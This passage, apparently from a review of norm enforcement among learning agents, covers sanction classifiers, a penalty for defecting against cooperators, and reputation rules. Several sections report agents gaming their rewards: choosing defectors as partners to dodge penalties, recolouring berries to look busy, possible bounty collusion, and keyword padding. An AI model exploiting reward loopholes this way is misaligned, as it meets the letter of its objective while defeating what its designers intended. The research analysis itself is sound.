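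If practice is what helps, a designer who only wants the agents to learn enforcement might instead place some marked dummies in the world early in training. This might give the agents the same practice without penalizing them for eating a harmless berry.

### Learning the rule from other agents' punishments

Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo. In a follow-up with an overlapping team, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left that decision to the group. Each agent learns to predict what the others punish, and earns a bonus for punishing the same things. The method works as follows:

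1. Whenever an agent is able to fire its beam and another agent is in range, the system records what the first agent sees. The record gets the label 1 if the agent then fires and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The system shares these records with all the agents. Each one uses them to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes such an image and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the group is to punish.
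3. When an agent fires, its classifier scores the image from just before the shot. The agent gains a bonus α if the score is at least 0.5 and loses β if it is lower. It gets nothing for holding its fire.
4. After 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, the classifiers stop learning. The agents' policies continue to learn.

A classifier learns by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. When the agent fires a shot, the penalty is about 0.1 if the classifier assigned that shot a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it assigned 0.1.

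Shots are rare, so a classifier trained on the raw records could do well by always predicting that nobody will fire. To prevent this, Vinitsky and colleagues averaged the training loss separately over a sample of shots and a sample of missed opportunities, and weighted the two averages equally. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the conduct is more typical of occasions when agents fired than of occasions when they didn't, not that the group usually punishes it.

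Suppose that early in training, agents shoot grey agents in 3 percent of encounters and coloured agents in 1 percent, and meet both equally often. With equal weighting, the ideal classifier scores grey agents at about 0.60 and coloured agents at about 0.33. Shooting a grey agent now earns a bonus and shooting a coloured one incurs a penalty, although the group almost always left both alone. The agents then shoot grey agents more often, so the small initial difference grows.

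Vinitsky and colleagues tried the method in two games in which agents have to do unrewarded work and agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any berry in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one. A berry earns an agent 1 point, or 2 if it is the colour that agent is rewarded more for, which is red for half of the agents and green for the other half. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents earn a point for each apple, and apples grow faster when the agents clean up mainly one of two kinds of pollution. If they clean both kinds equally, they gain nothing.

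Here, by contrast, a first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

In both games, groups with the classifier earned more than groups that used the same learning algorithm without it. These earnings account for reward lost to punishment but exclude the classifier's bonuses and penalties, so the gain didn't just come from points for agreeing with one another. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to fill more than half of the field on average over 20 runs. Agents with the classifier fired about as often as those without it in that game, and more often in Clean Up. They benefited because they punished different conduct, mainly free-riding and planting the wrong colour.

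Vinitsky and colleagues then changed parts of the method in Clean Up. When each agent learned only from punishments it had witnessed, the groups did better than groups without a classifier but worse than groups with shared records. Setting α and β to the same value reduced rewards slightly.

The groups did much worse when the classifiers never stopped learning. Their rewards rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause, but one of their explanations is that successful enforcement leaves the classifier with no new examples of free-riders. The classifier may then lose its ability to recognise them, so free-riding can return. The written taboo avoids this problem because the environment marks every offence in the same way.

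### A norm that none of the agents prefers

The method strengthens whatever pattern of punishment appears early, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. This helps a group settle on one colour but does not ensure that the colour is a good one. In some runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the agents happened to plant blue berries early and punish free-riders, and the group settled on blue, which is no agent's favourite.

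Switching such a field to green would double the reward per berry for half of the agents, while the others would still earn 1 point for each, so nobody would lose once the change was complete. But an agent that starts planting green gets punished, and the bonus α encourages other agents to keep punishing it.

Even so, the blue norm is much better than no norm. A site's chance of growing a berry is proportional to the number of berries of its colour, so a colour's total growth rises with the square of its share of the field. A field of one colour therefore grows three times as many berries as a field with equal thirds. A berry from the mixed field is worth at most 1.67 points on average if the agents share the berries out by taste. In the time the mixed field grows one berry, a blue field grows three, worth 3 points in total. A red or green field also grows three, worth 4.5 points in total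 if all the agents eat equally. These figures leave out the time the agents spend planting and punishing.

The classifier in effect got all the agents to do the same thing, but which thing they settled on was close to random. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many bad norms. It is a serious drawback for a designer trying to close a loophole, because a group that happens to start by punishing honest work could learn to suppress it.

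### What the designer still has to supply

The written taboo requires the designer to know which conduct is harmful, detect it without error and choose a suitable bounty and fine. Köster and colleagues say that they supplied both the classification of offences and a large reward for punishing them. Their experiment therefore tests whether agents can learn to enforce a correct rule, not whether they can find one.

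If the environment can already detect a taboo berry, it could subtract 35 points from the offender directly. That would avoid the 20 points lost in each punishment, the misdirected shots and any risk of staging. Leaving punishment to the agents makes more sense when no single designer controls every agent's reward. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from competing companies, which share the road with human drivers. Nobody can change all of their rewards, but any driver can honk at another.

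The classifier needs no list of offences, but its designer must still decide which actions count as punishment, make the records public, and choose α, β and the time when the classifiers stop learning. The designer must also make past conduct visible, because the classifier's input is a single image. In both games an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and turns grey when it has been eating instead of working. The learned method therefore also depends on a hand-written rule about past conduct.

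The agents found a loophole in that rule. Once most of the berries in Allelopathic Harvest were the same colour, there was little useful planting left to do, and agents that ate berries turned grey and looked like free-riders. They learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid this. Vinitsky and colleagues responded by making the chance of turning grey after eating a berry equal to the share of the field that is not the dominant colour. When 90 percent of the field is red, an agent that eats a berry has a 10 percent chance of turning grey.

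Clean Up has a simpler allowance, which lets an agent eat 20 apples in a row before the next one turns it grey. An agent that cleans one patch after every twentieth apple would therefore never look like a free-rider, despite doing very little work.

The bonus α is also a bounty, so the collusion condition applies to it. In Clean Up, α was 1 point, the same as an apple. A first hit takes no points from the target but freezes it for 25 steps, so the target loses only the apples it could have eaten in that time. If that is less than one apple, two agents could profit by taking turns, with one acting like a free-rider and the other shooting it once. Separate rewards make this arrangement hard to learn, and the extra shots in Clean Up are not evidence of it. A designer could reduce the risk by lowering α, which Vinitsky and colleagues set to 0.2 in Allelopathic Harvest.

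### Sanctions among language-model agents

These experiments used small networks that learned from scratch. Since 2025, researchers have studied similar questions with language models. Usually, these models are trained before the experiment begins and their weights don't change when another agent punishes them.

Some of these experiments have no bounty, so an agent that punishes another loses reward without compensation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language-model agents played a game in which each could contribute tokens to a common pool. Every round, they chose whether to join a group whose members could sanction one another. An agent does best when others do the punishing and it benefits from the resulting cooperation, so agents can free-ride on punishment as well as on contributions. Köster and colleagues' bounty removes this problem, but it has to stay below the collusion limit.

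Models also differ in how they use the power to punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) in which groups of twelve agents running the same model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. When the agents could also spend resources to punish each other, those running Anthropic's Claude did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while those running Google's Gemini punished too much and lost resources. These agents already had their habits when the experiment began, whereas the foraging agents learned restraint in training because they lost 20 points for each mistaken shot.

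Punishment may not deter a language model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports on a simulated society in which most agents that received a sanction went on to commit another crime, with a median delay of one hour of game time. One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its instructions were to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty. One such agent is weak evidence of how most would behave, but the case shows that the earlier designs depend on training. A 35-point fine works in the foraging game because the training algorithm makes the punished action less likely. Without that training, a sanction can affect the model only as text that it reads and interprets.

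Removing an offender works whether or not it is willing to respond. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) lets agents report one another for breaking written norms and warns them that a report may lead to a ban. A language model judge receives the norms and the accused agent's recent actions, then outputs 1 for a clear violation or 0 for none. The norms are still written rules, but a learned judge replaces the automatic mark. The judge can handle offences that a simple detector would miss, but innocent agents now depend on its accuracy. The instructions describe reporting as every agent's responsibility and offer no payment for it, so agents can't file reports just to collect a reward. An agent could still gain by getting a competitor banned.

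*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of learning a rule from punishments. A language-model agent enters a grid world, such as a café or a clothing shop, where 5 to 9 other agents follow a hidden and arbitrary norm. For example, agents might have to use a particular door or queue in a zigzag. When any agent breaks the norm, a red X appears on that agent for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and must then complete tasks without breaking it.

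Claude Opus 5 did best, completing the task without a violation in 55.3 percent of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, and in 90.7 percent when Li and colleagues told it the rule. Most of its difficulty was therefore in discovering the rule, which is a strong reason for designers to write the rule down when they can.

The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpunished. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It watched other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, and changed its mind only after it was punished itself. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier learns from unpunished acts automatically, because every missed opportunity to punish becomes a training example with the label 0.

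Ordinary reinforcement learning did worse. Li and colleagues trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps, subtracting points for violations and collisions. The better of two designs completed only 12.7 percent of episodes without a violation. The other could complete every task when there were no penalties, but its task success fell to 10.7 percent when there were. Longer training might have helped, since the earlier experiments ran for hundreds of millions of steps.

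Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. Its success rate on norms not used in training rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

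## The rule "do not defect against a cooperator"

One of the simplest history rules depends only on a single earlier move by one other agent. Since 2023, researchers have tested it on small learning programs and on a language model.

The setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A common version uses these points:

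| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | agent 0, partner 4 |
| Agent defects | agent 4, partner 0 | 1 each |

Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's past moves. The strategy Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A player that keeps defecting against it earns 4 points once and 1 point per round after that.

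Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the following reward for an agent in round t:

- −ξ if the agent defects and its opponent cooperated in round t − 1
- 0 otherwise.

The penalty ξ is a fixed positive number. Tennant and colleagues call an agent with this reward deontological, after the branch of ethics that judges actions by duties instead of results. In its pure form, the reward does not include the points from the game. It also does not constrain the agent once the opponent has defected, since the agent then gets 0 whichever move it chooses.

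### Rule-followers against a selfish learner

The agents in the 2023 study used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation. There were four situations, one for each combination of the two players' previous moves. Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds. Their moves were random at first and became less so over time. Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times, with ξ set to 5. A cooperator facing a defector got 1 point instead of 0, and mutual defection gave each player 2 points.

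Two rule-followers always ended up cooperating with each other. A selfish learner, whose reward was the points it earned in the game, learned to defect against everyone. When it played a rule-follower, the rule-follower was still cooperating at the end of all 100 runs. The rule-follower earned 1 point per round, although the rule allowed it to defect and earn 2.

The formula alone doesn't explain why the agent steadily cooperates after the opponent defects. The estimates in the table start at 0, and an agent that can always avoid the penalty by cooperating expects a future reward of exactly 0. After the opponent defects, the estimates for both actions therefore stay at 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The steady cooperation may have come from a detail such as how the program breaks ties. A designer who wants the agent to defend itself would have to reward it for doing so.

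### Choosing partners to avoid the penalty

A year later, the same researchers trained groups of 16 agents with different rewards (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*). In one group, eight agents followed the rule and the other eight each had a different reward. One of these eight was rewarded for every defection, and another for keeping the two players' total points low. Before each game, an agent saw every other agent's last move and picked a partner.

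The rule-followers learned to cooperate almost all the time, but they mostly picked the two agents just described, which defected against them. Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent can't break the rule against a partner that has just defected, so a defector is the safest choice.

Agents moved at random in 5 percent of games to keep exploring, and half of those moves were defections. With ξ again at 5, a well-trained rule-follower therefore lost 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points on average in a game against a cooperator and nothing in a game against a defector. This incentive was small, but the rule gave the agents no other reason to prefer one partner to another.

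This is a fairly pure case of reward hacking. The rule was meant to protect cooperators, but it led the rule-followers to avoid them. The rule-followers earned high reward under the rule but fewer points in the game than any other type of agent, while the defectors they picked did especially well. About 60 percent of players in this group cooperated, compared with around 70 percent in groups where most agents earned reward for the pair's total points or for cooperating with anyone.

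### Training a language model on the rule

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the rule to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. The prompt contained the table of points and both players' previous moves, but did not name the prisoner's dilemma. The model had to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect), and lost 6 points for any other answer.

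Tennant and colleagues trained the model for 1,000 episodes, with ξ = 3, and averaged the results over five runs. In each episode it played either five rounds against Tit for Tat or three against another copy that was also learning. Their main comparison used four rewards:

- With the points from the game alone, the model learned to defect against Tit for Tat.
- With the rule alone, it soon avoided defecting against a cooperator almost 100 percent of the time. It also came to prefer cooperating in general, which the rule doesn't require.
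- With the two players' total points, it learned to cooperate.
- With the game points minus the rule's penalty, it cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against a cooperator.

The rule could also partly reverse earlier training. A model that spent 500 episodes learning to maximize its own points and then 500 on the rule became more cooperative, though during training it cooperated less than a model trained on the rule throughout.

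Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with the same format but different points, renaming the actions "action3" and "action4". The model trained on the rule almost never defected after its opponent had cooperated and mostly defected after its opponent had defected, so it was responding to the opponent's previous move. The model trained on total points broke the rule just as rarely, but only because it cooperated nearly all the time.

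However, obeying the rule isn't always desirable. In one of the test games, each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and 0 if they choose differently. Once two agents are cooperating in this game, the rule penalizes either of them for defecting, even though both would score more if both defected. A high compliance score in this game means the model carried the rule over to a situation where it does harm.

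There is also some doubt about what the model learned. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models trained on the rule or on total points behaved worse, while the selfish model looked very moral because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperate. The trained models had attached fixed meanings to the two labels. A model that copied its opponent's last move, or that worked out each action's meaning from the table, would have passed this test.

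The new labels in the other tests don't fully rule out this kind of shortcut, because a model could treat "action3" as it had treated "action1". Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have relied on the order of the labels. When they replaced the table with a story about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, the choices moved closer to random, although the model trained on the rule still leaned towards cooperation.

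### What the formula leaves open

The rule looks only at the opponent's last move, so its effect depends on how the opponent reacts. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with the points in the table above and ξ = 3, and nothing precedes the first round:

| Agent's moves | Partner | Game points | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Either one | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 40 | 27 | 13 |
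| Always defects | Tit for Tat | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Alternates, defecting first | Tit for Tat | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The rule works well against a partner that always cooperates. Without the rule, an agent would earn 40 points by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating. With it, an agent that always defects is penalized in nine rounds and ends up with only 13 points.

Against Tit for Tat, an agent that defects from the start is penalized once. Its partner cooperates in round 1, so defecting in round 2 breaks the rule. The partner retaliates from round 2 onwards, so the agent can defect without penalty from round 3. The total penalty is 3 points whether the game lasts ten rounds or 10,000. An agent that starts defecting after a period of cooperation is penalized twice, because Tit for Tat takes a round to react.

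This loophole doesn't by itself make defection profitable. Under the rule alone, constant cooperation earns 0 and constant defection earns −3. With the game points included, the totals are 30 and 10, but 17 points of that 20-point gap come from Tit for Tat's retaliation and only 3 from the rule. The rule adds little when the partner already deters defection. If another part of the reward favoured lasting mutual defection, one or two penalties would do little to prevent it.

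The alternating agent exposes a different weakness, which is that the rule doesn't record who defected first. The agent defects in rounds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each time against a partner that is cooperating in that round. The rule never penalizes it, because the partner defected in the round before, even though that defection was only retaliation for the agent's own. The warehouse reward for rescues had the same flaw, since it ignored who had pushed the fallen robot.

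These calculations describe only what the rule permits. Tennant and colleagues did not report that agents trained on the rule learned to defect constantly or to alternate on purpose. The language model trained on the rule alone mostly cooperated, as the small Q-learning agents had.

The calculation may, however, explain why the model with the mixed reward cooperated half the time. The model trained on game points alone defected against Tit for Tat, although an agent that gives enough weight to later rounds would earn more by cooperating. With a discount factor γ, constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − γ) and constant defection earns 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation earns more whenever γ is above 1/3. The model's defection therefore suggests that training credited each answer mainly with the points from its own round.

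For such a short-sighted agent, defecting is always worth 1 extra point. The penalty of 3 outweighs that after the opponent has cooperated, but doesn't apply after the opponent has defected. The best policy is then to copy the opponent's last move, as Tit for Tat does. Each training episode began with randomly chosen previous moves. If both were cooperative, two copying players would cooperate throughout, and if both were defections, they would defect throughout. With one of each, they would take turns defecting. Averaged over these starting points, exactly half of the agent's moves are cooperative. The reported average fits this explanation, but it would also fit if some of the five runs had settled on cooperation and others on defection.

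### Whether a longer memory would help

Tennant and colleagues leave longer histories to future work. The obvious extension is to penalize defection if the opponent cooperated in any of the last five rounds. Against Tit for Tat, an agent that always defects would then be penalized in rounds 2 to 6, losing a total of 15 points. This is a stronger deterrent, but the penalties still stop after round 6.

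The longer window also makes the agent easier to exploit. An opponent could cooperate once every five rounds and defect in the other four, and the rule would never allow the agent to defect in return. If the agent obeyed, it would earn 3 points in every five rounds and its opponent would earn 19.

Tracking who defected first helps more. A designer could excuse a defection only if the other player has committed an unexcused defection and has not cooperated since. This would excuse Tit for Tat's retaliation but not the agent's continued defection. In the ten-round game, the agent that always defects would lose 30 points in penalties and the alternating agent 15, lowering their totals to −17 and 5.

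This rule needs only one yes-or-no record for each player, or four states in a reward machine. Reputation rules, which judge third parties by their record, depend on a similar distinction. The agent also has to see these records, as in the warehouse.

A better memory still doesn't give the agent a reason to defend itself or to choose cooperative partners. An agent that picks a known defector avoids every penalty. Adding the game points to the reward would probably help with both problems, since defecting against a constant defector earns 1 point instead of 0 and mutual cooperation earns 3. Tennant and colleagues did not try a mixed reward in the experiment where agents chose their partners.

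### Combining the rule with a learned judge

Tennant and colleagues have argued that designers should write down the principles and let agents learn how to act on them. Their earlier paper *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) suggests that rewards which explicitly encode moral values can reduce the risk of reward hacking, and notes that training on human feedback doesn't remove that risk. The experiment with partner choice is evidence that explicit rewards don't remove it either.

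The position paper *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining predefined rewards with reward models learned from people's preferences. Predefined rewards require few resources and are open to inspection, but they are simple and can't adapt to different users. Learned models can adapt, but they are resource-intensive, opaque and hard to control. The paper suggests that predefined rewards could provide a foundation, with a learned model adjusting the agent's behaviour to each user's moral preferences.

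The design of the written rule would determine how large an error in a learned judge it could offset. Suppose a designer adds the rule's penalty to the judge's score, and the judge mistakenly gives lasting mutual defection h points more per round than cooperation. With γ = 0.9, this error adds up to 10h points in the long run. Against Tit for Tat, the original rule subtracts at most 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 points, so an error of 0.6 points per round would be enough to make defection score higher than cooperation. If the rule remembered who defected first, the penalty would continue every round and add up to 30 points, so the error would have to exceed 3 points per round.

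Others doubt that training on such games teaches a model much about morality. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) objects that this work covers only game-theoretic scenarios, and that the training and test games in the Gemma experiments are too similar to prove that the model generalizes. It also criticizes the work for rewarding only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. The experiment with swapped labels supports the objection about generalization, because a small change to a familiar game disrupted the learned behaviour.

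An and Du instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model on written dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. Each training run targeted one moral framework, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled the action that framework favoured. The trained model gained 3 points for choosing that action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the framework, up to 2 points.

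On 50 new dilemmas, a score for how strongly the model favoured duty-based ethics over two other frameworks rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training, then declined. Training for virtue ethics brought no improvement. The dilemmas are more varied than the games, but their reward also has a loophole, because the model can raise the score of any answer by including the right keywords without reasoning any better. A wrong answer full of keywords still earns only 1 point, so it can't score higher than a right one.

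## Reputation rules that judge an agent by its record

The penalty for defecting against a cooperator suits pairs of agents that meet repeatedly. In a large market, two agents may meet only once, so neither can reciprocate later. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others, so an agent that helps a stranger gets help in return from third parties who learn about the act.

Researchers usually study reputation rules with the donation game. Each round pairs two agents at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. If the donor helps, it loses c points and the recipient gains b points, where b is greater than c. If it refuses, neither agent gains or loses points. The examples below use c = 1 and b = 5.

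Every agent has a public label, good or bad, and a written rule updates the donor's label after each act. The label resembles the taboo mark in the berry game, but other agents respond to it by withholding help instead of firing a beam. An agent that helps good recipients and refuses bad ones is called a discriminator.

### Four entries and sixteen rules

A second-order rule takes two facts into account: whether the donor helped, and whether the recipient's label was good or bad. That makes four cases. The rule assigns a new label to the donor in each case, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* lists the four that are most common in research:

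| The donor | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

The rules differ only in how they treat donors that meet bad recipients. Image scoring ignores the recipient's label altogether.

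*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) mostly used a running score instead of two labels. A player's score rose by 1 when it helped and fell by 1 when it refused. Each strategy had a threshold and helped any recipient whose score reached it. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players over many generations, with more successful strategies leaving more copies. Each generation had only 125 encounters, so the same two players were very unlikely to meet twice. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone with a score of at least 0. But when they added random mutations, cooperation rose and collapsed in endless cycles.

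They also analysed a version with two labels and found that cooperation can be stable only if q > c/b, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's label. With c = 1 and b = 5, donors would have to know the labels of more than 20 percent of the agents they meet.

### Why enforcing image scoring costs reputation

Suppose agent D refuses to help anyone and has a bad label. Agent A, whose label is good, meets D and refuses to help, as the arrangement needs agents to do. Image scoring still gives A a bad label. When agent B later meets A, B refuses too and also gets a bad label.

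Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that a discriminator lowers its own score when it refuses to help low scorers. Leimar and Hammerstein pressed this objection in 2001, arguing that under image scoring an agent has no reason to care about a recipient's score, because it receives help on the basis of its own.

The size of this incentive follows from a result in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025). If everyone else is a discriminator and the rule is second-order, a good label is worth exactly b points. The label lasts until the agent next acts as a donor. An agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each of its games, so on average it is a recipient once before then, gaining b points if its label is good and nothing if it is bad.

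Adding the value of the new label to the cost of helping gives these totals:

| The donor | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under image scoring, a donor does best by helping everyone, including D. D can therefore refuse every request and still collect 5 points from each donor that helps to keep its own good label. Once all donors behave this way, a bad label carries no penalty, so donors no longer have a reason to help. Similarly, in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles, unconditional helpers spread by chance among the discriminators, and defectors then took over.

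The last entry in the table fixes this if it gives a good label to a donor who refuses a bad recipient, because the donor can then refuse to help D without losing anything. Simple standing and stern judging both have this entry, but stern judging discourages helping D more strongly. A donor who helps D loses 6 points under stern judging and only 1 under simple standing.

That difference seems to affect how much agents cooperate. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 agents that copied successful strategies from one another, again with b five times c. Average cooperation was about 96 percent under stern judging, 75 percent under simple standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning.

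Earlier searches through larger sets of rules had reached a similar result. Ohtsuki and Iwasa considered third-order rules, which also depend on the donor's own previous label, giving eight cases and 2⁸ = 256 labelling rules. They identified eight combinations of a labelling rule and a way of acting, now called the leading eight, that sustain nearly full cooperation and resist invasion by any rare alternative. Image scoring is not one of the eight. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, all eight let a good donor refuse to help a bad recipient and stay good.

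In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) let the rules evolve. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 individuals, each tribe with its own third-order rule. When two tribes came into conflict, the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. In 500 simulations for each value of b, stern judging emerged as the dominant rule, even though it doesn't use the donor's previous label. Pacheco and colleagues say it succeeded because every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and because a single good move restores a lost reputation.

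The repair needs more information than image scoring because whoever updates the labels has to know the recipient's label at the time of the act as well as whether the donor helped. That label may depend on a long chain of earlier encounters, but the rule doesn't need to store them. It needs only the current label, which is one bit per agent, like the wider warehouse rule.

Some approaches avoid judging these refusals. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes a rule called Staying, under which a donor that meets a bad recipient keeps its previous label. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) kept image scoring but let agents choose whom to help. Agents could then pass over defectors and help someone else, and cooperation was almost complete. Partner choice helps only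 if the reward favours choosing cooperative partners, and it did not for Tennant and colleagues' rule-followers.

### What happens when agents learn from their own rewards

In the simulations described so far, successful strategies spread by copying. An agent trained by reinforcement learning instead has to discover from its own rewards that a good label is worth having. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents would discover this in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*.

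Ten agents played 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each. In every encounter, each agent chose whether to help the other. A central program labelled them by stern judging and assigned the wrong label one time in a thousand. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, and Anastassacos and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs.

When b was five times c, stern judging performed almost the same as a useless rule that labelled everyone bad. Models based on copying predict about 70 percent cooperation in a group of this size, but the learners reached only about 40 percent even when b was ten times c.

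Stern judging makes cooperation stable once it exists, but so is universal refusal. Early in training the agents behave erratically, so a good label brings little benefit, while refusing to help always saves a point. If a share d of the agents are discriminators and the rest refuse everyone, a good label is worth only d × b. Helping a good partner is therefore worthwhile only if d exceeds c/b, which is 20 percent here.

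Anastassacos and colleagues found almost exactly this threshold when they added agents with a fixed discriminating strategy. Cooperation rose abruptly once these agents made up 20 percent of the population, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes. The calculation suggests that 10 percent might be enough if b were ten times c, but the team tested the fixed agents only at the lower ratio.

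The other aid was an introspective reward, which mixed the points an agent actually earned with the points its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to 75 percent at most. The remaining problem was that learners received "good" and "bad" only as 1 and 0, so some learned to help partners labelled 1 and others those labelled 0. Fixed agents settle which label means what, and with both aids, making 5 percent of the agents fixed was enough for at least 90 percent cooperation.

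In a harder version, a randomly chosen agent, rather than a central program, labelled both partners after each encounter and earned nothing for doing so. Without aids, the agents learned to refuse everyone. When half the population was fixed, the learners still cooperated only 30 percent of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised this to 80 percent.

In about three-quarters of cases, those learners settled on image scoring to label others. It is easier to agree on than stern judging because learners don't also have to agree about the recipient. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the result as a stable equilibrium, although the totals above imply that a learner could earn more by also helping bad partners.

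### Reputations that agents learn to assign

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that gives agents a reason to rate others carefully. Each of 400 agents on a grid played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Every agent had one policy for choosing whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the rating policy according to how the neighbours then treated the agent.

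An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives. If it earns r points in the game, its training reward is

βr + (1 − β)Pr,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the reward is independent of reputation. Take β = 0.5 and suppose that mutual cooperation earns 1 point each, while an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 1.3. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 5.2 points, but with a reputation of 0.1 its reward is only 2.86. A cooperator in the same position earns 4 points, and with a reputation of 0.75 its reward is 3.5.

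Ren and colleagues compared this method with two others. Agents without reputations never cooperated. Agents that could see reputations, but whose rewards didn't depend on them, cooperated 95 percent of the time when defecting brought only a small advantage and never when it brought a larger one. With the full method, agents cooperated 100 percent of the time in the first case and 98 percent in the second. So when defecting brought the larger advantage, agents cooperated only if the ratings changed their rewards. A designer can arrange this only by controlling the training of every agent, which no one does in an open market.

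Awkwardly, the formula also makes a cooperator surrounded by defectors lose more if it has a better reputation, because its r is negative. In the example, if it loses 0.3 points in each encounter with a defector, the formula gives it a loss of 1.05 points with a reputation of 0.75 but only 0.66 with a reputation of 0.1.

A language model can also assign the labels. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of people helping or refusing to help, and asked them to label each donor good or bad. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old. All but one labeled helping a good person as good and refusing one as bad. Their labels differed when the recipient was bad, as they do under the written rules. Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

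The judgements of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and varied more with the situation described. A four-entry table can't be biased in this way, though the person who decides what counts as helping might be. When Pires and colleagues told four of the models that their goal was to maximize cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, the rule with the enforcement loophole.

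Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced labels with gossip in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Language-model agents played the donation game and never met the same partner twice. After each act, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Agents running six of the eight models tested never helped without gossip. With it, cooperation ranged from 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

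When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told which number was positive. Even when told, several models did worse than with gossip. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had the same difficulty with arbitrary labels, whereas language models already share a meaning for words such as "selfish".

### New identities

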